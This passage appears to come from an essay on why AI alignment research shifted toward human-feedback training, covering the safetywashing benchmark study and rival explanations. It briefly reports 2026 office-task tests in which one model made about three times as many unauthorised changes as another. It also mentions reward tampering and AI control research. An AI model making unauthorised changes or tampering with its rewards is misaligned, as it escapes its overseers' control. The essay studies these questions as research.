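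Irving's arrival from OpenAI helped change this. Hassabis doubted that a system could learn enough from text without contact with the world. Irving argued that text already contains the knowledge of people who do have that contact. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher. A chatbot that only writes text can't knock over objects and has little opportunity to interfere with an off-switch, so the older problems would have seemed less urgent even to someone who had never doubted the proposed solutions.

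Feedback research may also have grown because it was easy to measure and to recruit for. One founder recalled in the conversation published by Anthropic that, in 2016, people told him he would need to be very good at decision theory to help with AI safety, while OpenAI told him he could help as an engineer. Training large models on human preferences takes many engineers, and it produces numbers that a general audience understands, such as how often people prefer the new model. The older topics also produced numbers, such as the scores from SafeLife and REALab, but these came from small artificial worlds, and few people outside the field had a reason to care about them.

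### Do safety scores measure safety?

If researchers favour whatever raises a score, it matters what the scores measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on dozens of language models. They took the models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and found the single direction in which the models differed most. A model's position along that direction served as its general capability:

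$$c_m = \sum_b w_b\, x_{m,b}$$

where $x_{m,b}$ is the score of model $m$ on test $b$ and $w_b$ is the weight of that test. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed $c_m$. A correlation of 0.9, for example, would mean that capability accounts for $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the differences between models on that benchmark.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Many also correlated with the amount of computing power used in training. One of the researchers, replying to Ngo, said that benchmarks for alignment with human preferences were among them. A company could therefore train a bigger model and report its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

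The study supports Ngo's view that the boundary between the two kinds of research had blurred, but it can't show why anyone moved from one to the other. People prefer correct answers to wrong ones, so scores on a test of human preferences should rise with capability even if everyone involved is sincere. A correlation across many models also doesn't show how RLHF affected any one of them.

Ren and colleagues want the field to define safety research by goals that can be separated from general capability. Some of the older problems may meet that standard better than human preference does. In the office-task tests of 2026, two models had similar success rates, but one made about three times as many unauthorised changes as the other. One pair can't establish a pattern, but it does show that measuring side effects can reveal differences that success rates miss.

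### Comparing the explanations

The explanations differ in what they would lead one to expect, so the history gives some way of choosing between them.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Product incentives | Feedback research starts when it can improve a product, and grows most where it does | It started in 2017, before any product, but grew most at companies with chatbots |
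| Fashion | Researchers join work that is already prestigious | The first researchers met scepticism; most of the growth in safety papers came after 2023 |
| Good results | Successful methods grow and unsuccessful ones shrink | RLHF grew after each success, but Turner left impact measures after a fairly good result |
| A change in AI systems | The older problems fade with game-playing agents and return when language models can act | Both happened |
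| Measurable progress | Topics with clear scores grow fastest | RLHF grew, but so did interpretability, which is harder to score |

The dates and the decline of impact measures are the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Critics raised the main objections to impact measures in 2019, and by 2020 Turner shared several of them. He was then a doctoral student at a public university and was not selling a chatbot. If anything, he had stayed on the older problems because he was comfortable proving theorems. Companies also paid for research with less obvious commercial value. Interpretability was the second-largest topic in their safety papers from 2022 to 2024, although such research can bring a company prestige.

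The best evidence that incentives drove the shift is that human feedback was the largest topic in the companies' safety research during the years when it was turning language models into products. Publication counts are only a rough guide to money and staff, and Marks's account suggests that companies hold back some of their most commercial work, so feedback's real share may have been larger. Marks also pointed out that companies can assign people who don't care much about safety to alignment work that improves products. Work with no such benefit depends on the smaller number of people who do care.

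The evidence that fashion drove the shift is mostly indirect. One reply to *What just happened?* describes junior researchers who copied a respected group's work on AI control without understanding the group's reasons for it. The same could have happened with human feedback, but AI control is a later topic, and nobody seems to have asked the people who entered the field after ChatGPT why they chose their subjects.

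A combination of causes best explains the shift. Christiano and a few others began the feedback research because they thought it was the right approach, early results encouraged them, and the move to language models made the older problems seem remote. Commercial value then helped this work grow far larger than other alignment research. The role of commercial value is the least certain part of this account, because from about 2020 the same events support several explanations. When labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, OpenAI learned both that its alignment method worked and that it had a better product. DeepMind moved to language models partly because Irving had a good argument about them and partly because he warned that a rival was ahead.

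Separating the effects of company incentives from those of fashion requires cases where the two would have different effects, such as a safety method that works well but does nothing for a product. Decoupled approval, which worked well in tests in 2020, comes close. MONA, which relies on a similar idea, followed only in 2025. Incentives could explain the five-year gap, since neither method makes a chatbot more appealing. But chatbots had few ways to tamper with their rewards during most of that time, so researchers with no commercial motive might also have waited. Records of which safety projects the companies considered and turned down would be better evidence than this gap.
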